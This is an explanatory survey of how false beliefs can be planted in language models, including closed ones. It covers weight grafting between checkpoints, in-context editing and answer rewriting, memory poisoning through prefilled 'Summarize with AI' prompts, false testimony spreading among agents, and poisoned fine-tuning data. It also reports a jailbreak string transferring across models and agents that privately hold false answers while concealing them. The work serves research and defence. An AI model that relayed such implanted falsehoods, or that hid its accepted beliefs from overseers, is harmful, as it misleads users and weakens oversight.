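Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at different stages of training. A base checkpoint has learned to predict text, and post-training then turns it into an assistant. Because post-training starts from the base model's weights, the two checkpoints can still share much of their internal layout, as in the example of the related model whose key is at (0.9, 0.1).

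Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, moved beliefs between checkpoints using a method they call grafting. They fine-tuned a base model on synthetic documents, then added the resulting weight change to the post-trained model without further training. In a test of five false claims on Qwen3-14B, the grafted model scored 82 out of 100 for believing the claims, compared with 10 for the unmodified model and 93 for one trained directly on the documents. Grafting lowered general ability from 79 to 78, whereas direct training lowered it to 64.

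A weight change computed on one checkpoint can work on several later ones. Researchers tested this on OLMo-3-32B, whose developer publishes many stages of its training. They trained a concern for animal welfare into the checkpoint from just before post-training, then added the resulting weight change to later checkpoints on two branches, one for ordinary assistants and one for reasoning models. Both final models showed the behaviour, though more weakly than after direct training (42 against 57 on the assistant and 51 against 55 on the reasoning model). This method, called grafting, also worked on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights.

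Weight changes did not always transfer well, even between related models. When the training data consisted of conversations with bad medical advice, direct training made 15% of the model's answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Adding a change trained on a related model had almost no effect (0.13%) until the researchers tripled its strength, which raised the rate to about 16%. They suspect that the weights they trained the change on did not match the weights they added it to.

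Other researchers have moved fine-tuning between successive releases. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) took the difference in weights between a Llama base model and its assistant version, and added it to the base model of another release. It did this from Llama 3.0 to 3.1 and from 3.1 to 3.0. The result often performed about as well as Meta's own fine-tuned assistant. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) realigns the weights of two releases before moving the change. If the releases have different numbers of layers, it proposes removing layers from the longer model or repeating the last block of the shorter one.

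These experiments all moved fine-tuning updates, and no published study appears to have moved a ROME edit between checkpoints. The formula suggests that moving an edit could work when the keys have barely shifted, though perhaps less reliably than moving a fine-tuning update, because the edit depends on one key in one layer. Whether an edit survives later fine-tuning is a similar question, since fine-tuning can also shift the keys.

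An outsider could exploit kinship between models only if the closed model was descended from an open-weight one. This could happen if, for instance, a company fine-tuned a published model and kept the result private. An edit computed on the published model might then fit the private one quite well, but only the company could add it.

### Bridges between unrelated or differently sized models

If two models use different coordinates, it may be possible to learn a translation between them. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) did this for directions in a model's activations that make harmful tool calls (requests to run other software) more or less likely. They gave a small model and a larger model from the same family the same harmless inputs, recorded both models' activations at a chosen layer, and fitted a linear map from the small model's activations to the larger one's. Then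 they used the map to translate a direction from the small model and added the result to the larger model's activations as it ran.

They applied this to three pairs of models, the largest transferring from Llama-3.1-8B to the 70-billion-parameter version. In one example, Ministral-3-14B had refused to filter out job candidates who went to public school or lived in poor neighbourhoods. With a direction translated from the 8-billion-parameter version, it proposed a tool call that would filter them out.

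This shows that differences in coordinates can sometimes be overcome, but it helps little against a closed model because fitting the map requires the larger model's activations. Someone with that much access could almost run ROME on the larger model directly. The directions also controlled a kind of behaviour, and transferring a single fact would probably require a more precise map.

Another approach leaves the large models unedited and combines their output with that of a small edited one. *One for All* (2025) notes that ordinary editing methods need a separate edit for each model. Its method, OnceEdit, edits a small "plug-in" model and mixes its word probabilities with those of a larger model, counting the plug-in's more heavily when a question concerns an edited fact. One round of editing with 1,000 facts was enough for use with three larger models, which gave the new answers 99%, 95%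 and 84% of the time in a test that supplied the preceding words of the correct answer. *Logit Grafting* uses a similar method to transfer the effects of post-training between model families, matching up their vocabularies to do so.

These methods need different things from the model that receives the change:

| What someone moves | Access to the receiving model |
|---|---|
| A fine-tuning update between related checkpoints | Write access to weights of the same shape |
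| A fine-tuning update after realignment | Read and write access to the weights |
| An activation direction, through a learned map | Read access to activations, and control over them while the model runs |
| The output of an edited plug-in model | Word probabilities at each step, and control over how the system chooses the next word |

A customer who sends text to a closed model has none of this control. If the API returned enough probabilities, she could combine them with a plug-in's output in her own product, but this wouldn't change the answers other customers get.

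### What outsiders have recovered from closed models

APIs have sometimes revealed more about a model's internals than their owners intended. Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. This layer is a matrix that turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If a model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, its lists of scores can vary in at most 4,096 independent ways, however many prompts someone tries. The researchers collected enough lists to count the independent ones, which gave them the size of each model's hidden state, or its width. It was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They also found the width of GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI confirmed and asked them not to publish.

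The attack by Carlini and colleagues recovered the final matrix only up to multiplication by an unknown matrix, so the layer's coordinates remained unknown. They show that such queries cannot resolve this ambiguity, because different versions of the model would give the same outputs. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers, which include the middle layers that ROME edits, and no immediate practical consequences of knowing the final layer.

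The attack relied on two API features: the probabilities of the most likely tokens and a "logit bias" setting that raises or lowers the score of chosen tokens. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Later papers disagree about what remains available. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) still lists logit bias among the features of OpenAI's API. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) gives 20 token probabilities as a typical limit, but *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now return only the probability of the token the model produced and no longer offer logit bias. The papers may differ because providers have different rules.

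Even under those tighter limits, Ellis and colleagues could roughly estimate a model's size. They sampled repeatedly from unusual prompts until many prompts had produced the same set of tokens, which gave them enough probabilities to estimate the width. They estimated the number of layers from how long the model took to respond to long inputs. On 32 open-weight models, whose true sizes could be checked, the width estimates were off by 23% on average. For models with at least 3 billion weights, the estimates of depth and total number of weights were off by about 53%. The method typically took hundreds of billions of tokens per model and recovered no weights. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes altering the scores slightly to hide the width as well.

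An attacker who recovered every weight this way could calculate a ROME edit but could not install it in the provider's model. Stolen details could still help someone design better inputs, and Carlini and colleagues mention that knowing the final layer might improve other attacks.

### Why text can transfer

Open-weight models have proved useful for finding inputs that work against closed ones. Gupta and colleagues point to GCG, a 2023 method that searches for a string of text that makes an open-weight model comply with harmful requests. A string developed on Vicuna raised harmful compliance by around 24% on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2, although its designers had no access to the internals of those four models.

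A string can transfer between models because they can receive the same input even when their internal representations differ. Two models may keep vaccines at entirely different keys, but both receive the word "vaccines" and convert it into their own coordinates. Models trained on similar text also learn to respond to it in similar ways. Transfer is still unreliable. When Gupta and colleagues developed strings on pairs of models that handle both text and images, and tried them on 14 others, the success rate of a single string ranged from 0 to 100% depending on the model.

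These strings stopped models from refusing requests, which is different from making them state a false claim. An attacker may not need to optimise anything to do that, since a plain sentence claiming that vaccines contain microchips means much the same to every model. Text used as training data may even pass some of one model's traits to another.

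## Changing a closed model's answers through prompts, memory and retrieved text

An outsider who can't change a closed model's weights can still give it false text. The model's answers depend on its weights and its context, which is all the text it receives with the question: the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, saved notes, and any documents the system has looked up. In-context editing inserts the new "fact" into that text.

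### Editing before the answer and after it

The plainest version is a single sentence ahead of the question. IKE adds worked examples. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make LLMs Forget*, write the full input as

p_edit(s, r, o′) ⊕ p(s, r).

Here p(s, r) is the user's question, p_edit is the editing text with the new object o′, and ⊕ joins the two. In the vaccine example, the model would read a passage stating that vaccines contain microchips, and then the question of what vaccines contain. The passage also includes demonstrations built on other facts of the same kind, which show the model when to use a new fact and when to leave its answer unchanged. The 2025 position paper by Youssef and colleagues lists 33 examples for a single IKE edit. In tests on GPT2-XL, the editing text lengthened the average input from 8 tokens to 877.

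In GPT-J, an older open-weight model, more than 60% of the original top answers were still among the ten most likely answers after an IKE edit.

In *Knowledge Editing on Black-box Large Language Models*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined which editing methods work when a model returns only text. Their closed model was the version of ChatGPT available at the time. They also proposed postEdit, which leaves the prompt unchanged and rewrites the model's answer afterwards.

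The method runs on the developer's side. ChatGPT first answers the user's question as usual. A search tool then finds the stored edit most similar to the question. A fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights takes the question, the edit and the answer as input, and either changes the relevant words or signals that the answer should stay the same. To train this model, the researchers collected ChatGPT's original answers, used GPT-4 to write edited versions, and discarded those that failed automatic checks.

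The table gives scores out of 100 on CounterFact, a set of invented changes to real facts.

| Method | Direct question | Reworded question | Question about another subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fact stated in the prompt | 85 | 87 | 64 |
| IKE | 94 | 86 | 85 |
| postEdit | 97 | 95 | 99 |

In the first two columns, a response earns half the credit for including the new answer and half for leaving out the old one. A response with neither still gets 50, so the scores overstate how often ChatGPT gave the inserted fact. IKE's demonstrations helped mostly in the last column, where ChatGPT should ignore the edit. postEdit also kept far more of ChatGPT's original wording than IKE, with an overlap score of 93 compared with 22.

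OpenAI has since replaced that version of ChatGPT, and the IKE scores may not hold for newer models. postEdit depends less on the closed model because a separate program changes the answer. Song and colleagues designed it so that a company could keep its edits private from the provider. This privacy would also help an attacker, because the provider never receives the false claim and its filters can't inspect it. But postEdit changes only the text the user reads, so the closed model itself never produces the false answer.

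### How firmly a model holds a prompted claim

Repeating a sentence from the prompt is a weak form of belief. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to produce a stronger form, in which a model treats any statement in a labelled part of its prompt as its own knowledge. Safety researchers could then, for instance, convince a model that it was not being tested. The study used only open-weight models, with 7 to 27 billion weights.

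Researchers put one false fact in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), let the model reason, and had another model judge the reply. A reply counted as belief only if it acted on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. In a test with 80 false facts, the original Qwen3-8B followed the fact in 30% of replies, but only 8% of all replies counted as belief.

The claims were even less effective when a user objected. In this test, the user first asked whether the model was sure, then said that authoritative references stated the opposite. The original model still asserted the false fact at the end of only 0.6% of conversations.

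The researchers also used a tool that translates the values in the model's middle layers into likely words. At each layer, they counted how many of the top ten were words such as "false" and "mistaken". The original model averaged 0.53 such words just after a false claim, compared with 0.007 after a true one. It apparently represented the claim as false even though its answers sometimes agreed with it.

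Fine-tuning made the model more likely to accept false facts from its prompt. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on generated documents about many false facts, with each document's fact placed before it in the labelled part of the prompt. They then tested the model on facts it had not seen in training. On simple questions, belief rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. When the user objected, the trained model kept to the false fact in 47% of conversations, and in 55% after a further round of training that penalised it for mentioning the prompt.

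Models still resisted facts that contradicted basic knowledge, and they tended to cite the prompt as their source for events dated after their training data ended. After training, Qwen3.6-27B, the largest model tested, followed about 90% of the facts, but at most 20% of its replies did so without citing the prompt.

An outsider who can only write text can't do this training, so the relevant results for a closed model are those from models without it. They suggest that a careful user would often get a warning, because the model would attribute the odd claim to its instructions. The warning would be weaker in a product meant to answer from supplied documents, where "according to the information provided" sounds normal. The label around the fact may also have made its source unusually obvious.

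Repeating a false claim works better than stating it in one labelled sentence. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) put models in a chat with an attacker that kept asserting a plausible false answer, such as the wrong birthplace for a Dutch painter. After every round, they asked each model for its answer in a separate call that the others couldn't see. With one attacker and one other model, the other model gave the false answer 45.6% of the time after 16 rounds, and 38.6% of the time when it had answered correctly beforehand.

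The researchers tested six models, including a closed one, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In groups of ten with three attackers, 67% of the honest Gemini agents finished with the false answer. Some may have been summarising the discussion, so the researchers asked again for each agent's own answer, and 57% still gave the false one.

How much a model knew did not predict how well it resisted. Tencent's HY3 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B each answered 85% of the CounterFact questions correctly before the discussion. With three attackers present, HY3 gave up 25% of the facts it had known and GPT-OSS-120B gave up 80%. A success rate measured on one model, such as the 93% that Mao and colleagues got with IKE on GPT-4, is therefore weak evidence about another. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is a small, inexpensive model from 2025, so its results are a poor guide to the strongest closed models of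 late 2026.

### Who can put text in front of someone else's model

A false claim that a user types into a chatbot affects only that user's answers. To mislead other people, an attacker needs to control either some of the text the model receives when those people use it or the path by which its answers reach them. An attacker could do this from four obvious positions.

| Who supplies the text | Whose answers change | How long the change lasts |
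|---|---|---|
| The developer of an application | Everyone who uses the application | As long as the developer keeps the text in the prompt |
| A reseller or router between user and provider | Everyone whose requests pass through it | As long as the operator keeps adding the text |
| The author of a page that the system retrieves | People whose questions bring up the page | Until the page changes or the system stops retrieving it |
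| Anyone who can write to an assistant's memory | The user who owns the memory | Across conversations, until someone deletes the entry |

Developers can change a closed model's answers without an attack because they write the system prompt. They can add a false claim about a competitor to it in the same way they add a shop's return policy. They can also run a tool like postEdit on the answers. A provider's staff can change the prompt behind a public chatbot too, but this requires inside access.

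A reseller or router has nearly the same power and less reason to use it openly. Youssef and colleagues warn that a service built around a model's API could add an editing prompt to each question without users seeing the final prompt. They report no service that has done this. The user's best check is to ask the provider's model the same question directly, but answers vary between runs, so a single difference would prove little.

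Someone who publishes a web page has less control. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a collection of documents or the web and adds what it finds to the prompt. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) describes an "external-content adversary" who controls web pages, PDFs, emails or code repositories that a system may later retrieve or summarise. This person needs no account with the provider. However, the attack works only if the system retrieves the page and the model relies on it over the other search results. A reader who follows the citation may also recognise the source as a poor one.

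The best-documented campaign targeted memory. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot save facts and preferences and use them in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to insert themselves into this memory through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

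Microsoft's researchers reviewed links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and legal services. All of the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. The buttons were easy to add with ready-made tools, which were marketed as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

Most of the published examples asked the assistant to trust a source rather than stating a fact. The most aggressive ones inserted whole paragraphs of marketing copy, with factual claims about what a product could do. An instruction to trust a source could do more damage than a single false fact, because it may affect answers on any subject the source covers. Microsoft points out that some of the sites have comment sections, so an assistant that trusts the site might also trust what strangers write there.

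The 50 prompts are attempts, and Microsoft does not say how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction, or how much the assistants' later answers changed. It reports that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in Copilot. Each success would have affected only the person who clicked, so a company would need a click from every user it wanted to influence.

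### From an edited model to an unedited one

Some products combine several models that exchange messages, each acting as an agent with its own role. In such a product, an edited open-weight model can influence a closed one through the messages it sends.

*Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this among open-weight models. The attacker, who could change one agent's weights but not its prompt, first trained the agent to prefer long answers full of supporting evidence, then used ROME to insert a false fact. The edited agent joined four unedited copies of the same model for three rounds of discussion.

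None of the unedited agents gave the false answers on their own. After the discussion, they gave the false answers to CounterFact questions 42% of the time with Vicuna 7B, 38% with Llama 3 8B and 51% with Gemma 7B. The rates were between 22% and 43% on a second dataset, and between 10% and 18% when the false facts were offensive. The unedited agents also influenced the edited one. The edited Vicuna agent gave the inserted answer 99% of the time when alone and 63% of the time in the group.

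Fabricated evidence accounts for some of the attack's success. In a separate test without discussion, Vicuna accepted 48% of false answers when the prompt stated them without evidence, but 87% when the prompt included evidence that Vicuna itself had made up.

The false claims also affected answers after the conversation ended. Ju and colleagues stored the discussions in a searchable collection and later let unedited agents consult it when answering questions, without the edited agent present. With ten retrieved passages, the unedited agents gave the false CounterFact answer 40% to 51% of the time.

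Later work shows that an attacker who can choose what an agent writes does not need to edit the model's weights. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the attackers only posted messages. One attacker among ten agents left 44.8% of the others with the false answer, averaged over the six models and three sets of questions, compared with 0.6% with no attacker. Three attackers raised this to 60.5%. Honest agents helped spread the false answer. In a given round, an agent that had not yet adopted it had a 9% chance of doing so if no honest agent had, and a 66% chance if five or more had.

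More recent closed models are also vulnerable to false testimony. Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, ran groups of five agents on GPT-5.5, Grok-4.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek-v4-pro. Each agent knew part of a story about an object that people kept moving, and the group had to work out where it ended up. Most of the group reached the right answer in 72.5% of runs when every agent was honest, and in 14.2% when one agent with key information lied. Grok-4.5 did best in the honest groups and worst in the groups with a liar. The false claim kept spreading through honest agents even after the liar had left.

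The facts in this experiment came from made-up stories, so no model could have learned them in training. The experiment therefore doesn't show a prompt overriding what a model knows. It more closely resembles agents sharing reports about a customer's account or the state of a server, where the model has nothing to check a claim against.

An edited agent is most useful to an attacker who can't control its prompt, for example when a developer unknowingly downloads an edited model and runs it alongside a closed one. The closed model might then repeat the edited model's false claim to the developer's customers. None of these experiments tested an edited model with a closed one, because every group of agents ran on copies of a single model.

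### Editing or prompt injection?

Someone might object that none of this is editing. Security researchers already call much of it prompt injection, which Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define as getting a model or application to treat attacker-controlled content as instructions. Microsoft classifies the memory campaign as prompt injection and memory poisoning. On this view, calling these methods editing attacks wrongly suggests that an old problem is a new way to attack closed models.

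Researchers have long counted in-context methods such as IKE as knowledge editing, and Song and colleagues use the term in the title of a paper on models that can be accessed only through text. Unlike an injected instruction, an in-context edit can be a plain false statement, so a filter that looks for commands may let it through.

Still, the objection is right about what matters for closed models. Weight edits worried researchers because they are copied with the model, leave nothing in the prompt, and affect every user. An in-context edit has none of these properties, and anyone who can see the full prompt can read it. Success with IKE on a closed model shows that the model's answers depend on its prompt, which is also what makes the model useful.

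### Detecting and undoing an edit in the context

An edit leaves signs in the model's output. Youssef and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish IKE-edited questions from ordinary ones using the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens. On GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Llama 3.1 8B, its F1 score, which reflects both missed edits and false alarms, was between 83 and 86 out of 100. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) also reports that output probabilities alone are enough to detect IKE.

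There are two problems with using this classifier on a commercial system. It needs ten probabilities, but Ellis and colleagues found that most providers now return only one. The comparison was also easy, because the edited prompts contained hundreds of tokens of editing text while the ordinary prompts contained only a question. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise any prompt that supplies an answer, and nearly every legitimate prompt does so in a product that retrieves documents.

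The same researchers tried to reverse edits by placing a special "reversal token" r between the editing text and the question. They tuned it to minimise

KL[P_r ‖ P_o] + KL[P_n ‖ P_o].

KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. P_o is the model's output for the question alone, P_r is its output with the edit and the token, and P_n is its output with the token but no edit. The first term favors a token that cancels an edit, and the second favors one that does nothing when there is no edit.

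The best tokens were lists of numbers like those a model uses internally to represent words, but they matched no entry in its vocabulary. With one to ten of them, Llama 3.1 8B returned to its original answer about 84% of the time on average, compared with 0.6% without them. They also changed roughly 9% of its answers to unedited questions.

Tuning or inserting such a token requires access to the model's internals, so the provider of a closed model could use this defence but its customers couldn't. The researchers therefore looked for real tokens that anyone could type and that had the same effect. On GPT2-XL and GPT-J, the marker that opens a text in training often worked, probably because it signals the start of a new context. On Llama 3.1 8B, no token they found did better than 1%. In the 2026 benchmark, trying to reverse edits by prompting also gave only partial and unstable recovery.

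Even a provider would have trouble using reversal tokens routinely, because they make the model ignore whatever comes before them. The model would ignore a planted falsehood, but also the company handbook it is supposed to consult. The provider would also have to know where the supplied text ends and the user's question begins, which a dishonest developer or router could obscure.

Most practical defences try to control which text reaches the model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list approved sources, labels that record where each passage came from, filtering during retrieval, and separate memories for separate users. Microsoft says it filters known injection patterns, keeps user instructions apart from outside content, and lets Copilot users see and delete saved memories. Deleting a memory entry removes the edit completely, but the user first has to suspect that something is wrong.

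Groups of agents are harder to protect, partly because agents often don't reveal the false answers they have accepted. In experiments by Huang and colleagues with three attackers present, honest agents privately held the false answer in 51.6% of turns but publicly endorsed it in only 19.7%. Asking each agent privately would reveal more, but it would have to be done early, because about 80% of the eventual damage had occurred by the fourth round. When Yan and colleagues added observers with no first-hand information, groups settled on the wrong answer less often but did not find the right one more often.

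These defences work only if whoever runs the application wants accurate answers. If the developer or router is the attacker, filters on retrieved pages and memory do nothing, and the provider sees at most a prompt that looks like any other customer's instructions.

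## Changing facts through a provider's fine-tuning service

Some providers will train a closed model on a customer's own examples, which changes how that customer's version answers even when the prompt contains nothing unusual.

### What the customer sends and what comes back

The customer uploads a file of examples, usually short conversations that pair a user's message with the reply the customer wants. A dishonest customer might pair questions about vaccines with the answer "microchips". The provider trains the model on the file and sets up a private endpoint, an address where the customer's software can send requests. The customer never receives the weights and has little control over the training. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), a test of such services, reported that OpenAI let customers set only the size of each training step, the number of examples per step and the number of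 passes through the file. Google also let them choose the size of the adapter.

An adapter is the small set of extra weights that low-rank adaptation trains. The provider freezes a matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B. For an input x, the layer then computes

Wx + B(Ax)

instead of Wx. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 32, which means that A has 32 rows and B has 32 columns, the adapter holds about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. The provider can keep one copy of W for everybody and add B(Ax) only for the customer who trained it.

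Even a very small adapter can hold a false fact. Slocum and colleagues normally used adapters of rank 64 to implant beliefs, but rank 1, the same as a ROME edit, also worked when they trained ten times as long.

This arrangement limits the reach of an attack. If a bank trains its version of a closed model to state something false, the bank's customers get the false answer but users of the public chatbot don't. The bank could also put the claim in the system prompt, which it already controls. Fine-tuning would mainly help it hide the claim, since someone who read the prompt wouldn't see it.

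An honest customer with bad data is a more serious worry. Wu and colleagues describe one use in which a hospital wants a model to know its current medical guidelines. The hospital might buy its training examples from a contractor or take some from a public dataset. Whoever wrote those examples could insert a false claim without having an account with the provider, and the hospital would pay to train the model on it.

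The false examples don't have to make up most of the file. In an experiment in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), researchers tainted 10% of the data for preference tuning, which trains a model on judgements about which answers are good. The model soon came to prefer the false facts, including fake financial news. The researchers put the tainted examples directly into the training set, as a dishonest contractor could, so the experiment doesn't show how easily an outsider could add them.

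### What commercial services could teach in 2024

Wu and colleagues tested five closed models through the fine-tuning services that OpenAI and Google sold at the time. They used four sets of facts. One set was news from September 2024, and another was details of invented people, such as Falekefud Rabajevu, a farmer who weighs 126 pounds. Both were new to the models. The other two sets replaced facts that the models had already learned. One consisted of real changes to medical guidelines, and the other gave made-up names to functions in Scikit-Learn, a popular programming library. The renamed functions come closest to an editing attack, because those "updates" were false.

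The services trained the models on question-and-answer pairs, making up to 30 passes through each set. The researchers then asked the models the same questions, and then altered versions. For news and people, they reworded the question. For medicine, they described a patient, and for programming, they asked for a line of code that used the renamed function. The table gives the best scores in per cent, first for the original question and then for the altered one.

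| Facts | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 100 / 98 | 100 / 66 | 100 / 56 | 0 / 0 | 6 / 0 |
| Invented people | 100 / 89 | 99 / 35 | 91 / 19 | 4 / 2 | 5 / 1 |
| Renamed functions | 100 / 18 | 100 / 6 | 94 / 6 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 |
| Medical guidelines | 96 / 54 | 60 / 36 | 72 / 30 | 16 / 16 | 26 / 22 |

OpenAI's models memorised nearly all the new facts, except some of the medical ones, but they often failed when the question differed from the one in training. After training, GPT-4o correctly gave 75 as the new age for routine vaccination against RSV, a respiratory virus. But when asked about a healthy 72-year-old, it still recommended the vaccine and cited the old threshold of 60.

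The models also applied some facts too widely. After learning that it was 103 degrees at Dodger Stadium for the first pitch on September 8, 2024, they gave the same temperature for that date in 2030. They improved little or not at all on questions that combined facts about two people, such as which of them was heavier.

The paper's overall averages for altered questions are 37% for new facts and 19% for updated ones. Both include Google's models, which learned almost nothing and, when asked about the invented people, mostly replied that they knew of no such person. Without Google's models, the averages are about 60% and 25%. Wu and colleagues suspect that Google's fine-tuning was too weak to overcome the models' earlier training to refuse. That result is two years old and is weak evidence about Gemini 3.5 Flash.

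In 2024, a customer could make an OpenAI model give a false answer to a particular question, but could not rely on it giving the same answer when users worded the question differently. *From Style to Facts* (2025) similarly found that models able to state a fact learned through fine-tuning were generally poor at using it in multi-step reasoning. Wikipedia-style articles were among the least effective kinds of training text.

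Fine-tuning can also have side effects. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes an experiment that trained a model on a mixture of facts it had already learned well and facts it hadn't learned. Training on the new facts made the model forget some well-learned facts that weren't in the mixture. A company that noticed its tuned model getting unrelated things wrong might look more closely at the training data.

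### Training on thousands of documents

Wu and colleagues mostly trained on one wording of each fact, repeated many times, whereas synthetic document fine-tuning uses thousands of different texts. Wang, Griffin and colleagues developed this method, mostly at Anthropic, for safety research and described it in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (2025). They hoped, for instance, to protect against misuse by teaching a model false information about dangerous subjects. When they did this for four subjects and then bypassed the model's refusals, it almost always gave the false information.

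The method starts with a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then writes documents that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbook passages, and the researchers train the target model on them. Wang and colleagues normally used 40,000 documents. They counted a model as believing a claim if it behaved consistently with the claim in many contexts.

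Some of their claims were plausible, such as that twelve countries were bidding to host the 2034 World Cup (Saudi Arabia was the only bidder). Others were absurd, such as that the result of a sum depends on where it is calculated. The models adopted all but the most implausible claims. In the strictest test, the researchers showed a model the true and false accounts together and asked which was more likely. Belief in the false accounts fell steadily in this test as the claims became less plausible.

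The result could also depend on the test. Claude 3.5 Haiku, trained on documents with the wrong law of gravity, used that law to solve a physics problem but recognised it as false when shown it beside the real law.

Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the most implausible claims. Overall belief in the claims was roughly the same across the three models, so greater ability did not make them more resistant.

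### How deep the false beliefs went

Slocum and colleagues compared this method with prompting and AlphaEdit, partly by asking questions several steps removed from the false claim. After teaching a model that cakes bake at 450°F, for example, they asked it to estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. A model that had absorbed the claim should allow for ovens that run hotter and wear out sooner. On these questions, prompted and document-trained models usually reasoned in line with the false claim, while AlphaEdit's edits rarely had any effect. Giving AlphaEdit many more rewrites of each claim did not consistently help.

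To test how firmly the models held the false claims, the researchers told them that they had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. Belief dropped substantially in the prompted models but only slightly in the document-trained ones. When Claude 4 Sonnet spent four turns pointing out contradictions, the document-trained models sometimes tried to persuade Claude that the claims were true. Models trained only on English documents gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English.

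The researchers could predict fairly well which false claims would be hard to teach the model. Before fine-tuning, they measured how much probability the model gave to the false answer in a multiple-choice question about each claim. This probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. Asking the model to rate how plausible each claim was predicted the outcome less well.

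Cost is a minor obstacle. False beliefs typically appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, although the least plausible claims needed more. Generating the full 40,000 documents for one claim cost about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or $16 with a cheaper model. Each new claim needs its own training run. Sutradhar and Roger avoid this by training a model once to accept whatever facts appear in its prompt, but their models matched synthetic document fine-tuning on only some tests.

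Variety in the training documents seems to explain much of the difference from the 2024 results. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a single text, it did about as well on direct questions as after training on varied documents, but much worse on questions that required it to use the claim elsewhere. The low scores for altered questions in *FineTuneBench* may therefore have come partly from the training data. Wu and colleagues tried three other ways of presenting the facts, without better results, but none used thousands of different texts.

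Recognising that documents are fake does not seem to stop a model from learning from them. When asked to judge the training texts, the original Llama model rated most of them as highly artificial, yet it still learned from them. Slocum and colleagues also put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was written to make a model believe something false. The notice weakened belief in only the most implausible claims. Training on conversations in which the model was told to pretend that the claim was true did prevent the belief from taking hold, perhaps because the model learned to play a role.

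There is some doubt about what these tests measure. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which replicates some of the results of Wang and colleagues, argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than a single, clear belief that can be checked. This is a problem for researchers who need a model to rely on a false belief in every context. It matters less to a chatbot user who asks for an oven temperature and gets a wrong answer.

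Later experience has been more mixed. Apollo Research's *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (2026) describes work on OpenAI's two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. The models could usually recall the implanted facts when asked, but often did not use them in relevant tasks. Results improved when the documents closely resembled the test situation. That is harder to arrange when many people will use the model for different purposes.

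Training could also damage the model. Between 2% and 10% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers trailed off into random text, although this almost never happened with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Further tests showed a loss of general ability. Slocum and colleagues had also found that models brought up the implanted subject where it didn't belong. One model, trained on false claims about a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug when asked about choosing a career in health policy. Mixing in ordinary web text and training the model to link the claim to a special tag made these stray mentions much rarer.

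### Which models were closed, and who trained them

Most of these experiments used models that anyone could download. The table lists the studies that trained closed models and the access their researchers had.

| Study | Closed models | Who trained them |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash | Customers of OpenAI and Google |
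| Wang and colleagues | Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Researchers at Anthropic, which owns the models |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Presumably customers of OpenAI, since Anthropic does not have the weights |
| Slocum and colleagues | The GPT-4.1 family | Outside researchers, presumably as customers of OpenAI |

The Claude results show that a leading company's closed models can learn false claims in much the same way as open-weight ones. But Wang and colleagues had the provider's help, which an ordinary customer would not have. Anthropic reports that it has since used the same kind of training on Claude, with generated documents that reflect the principles it wants the model to follow.

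The GPT-4.1 experiment is the best evidence of what a customer could do. Slocum and colleagues could not train the GPT-4.1 models on plain documents, so they generated conversations in which the assistant treated the false claim as true. The method worked very well, and it worked best on GPT-4.1, the largest model in the family. On this evidence, an outsider could give a closed model a false belief without seeing its weights, though the belief would exist only in the version the outsider trained.

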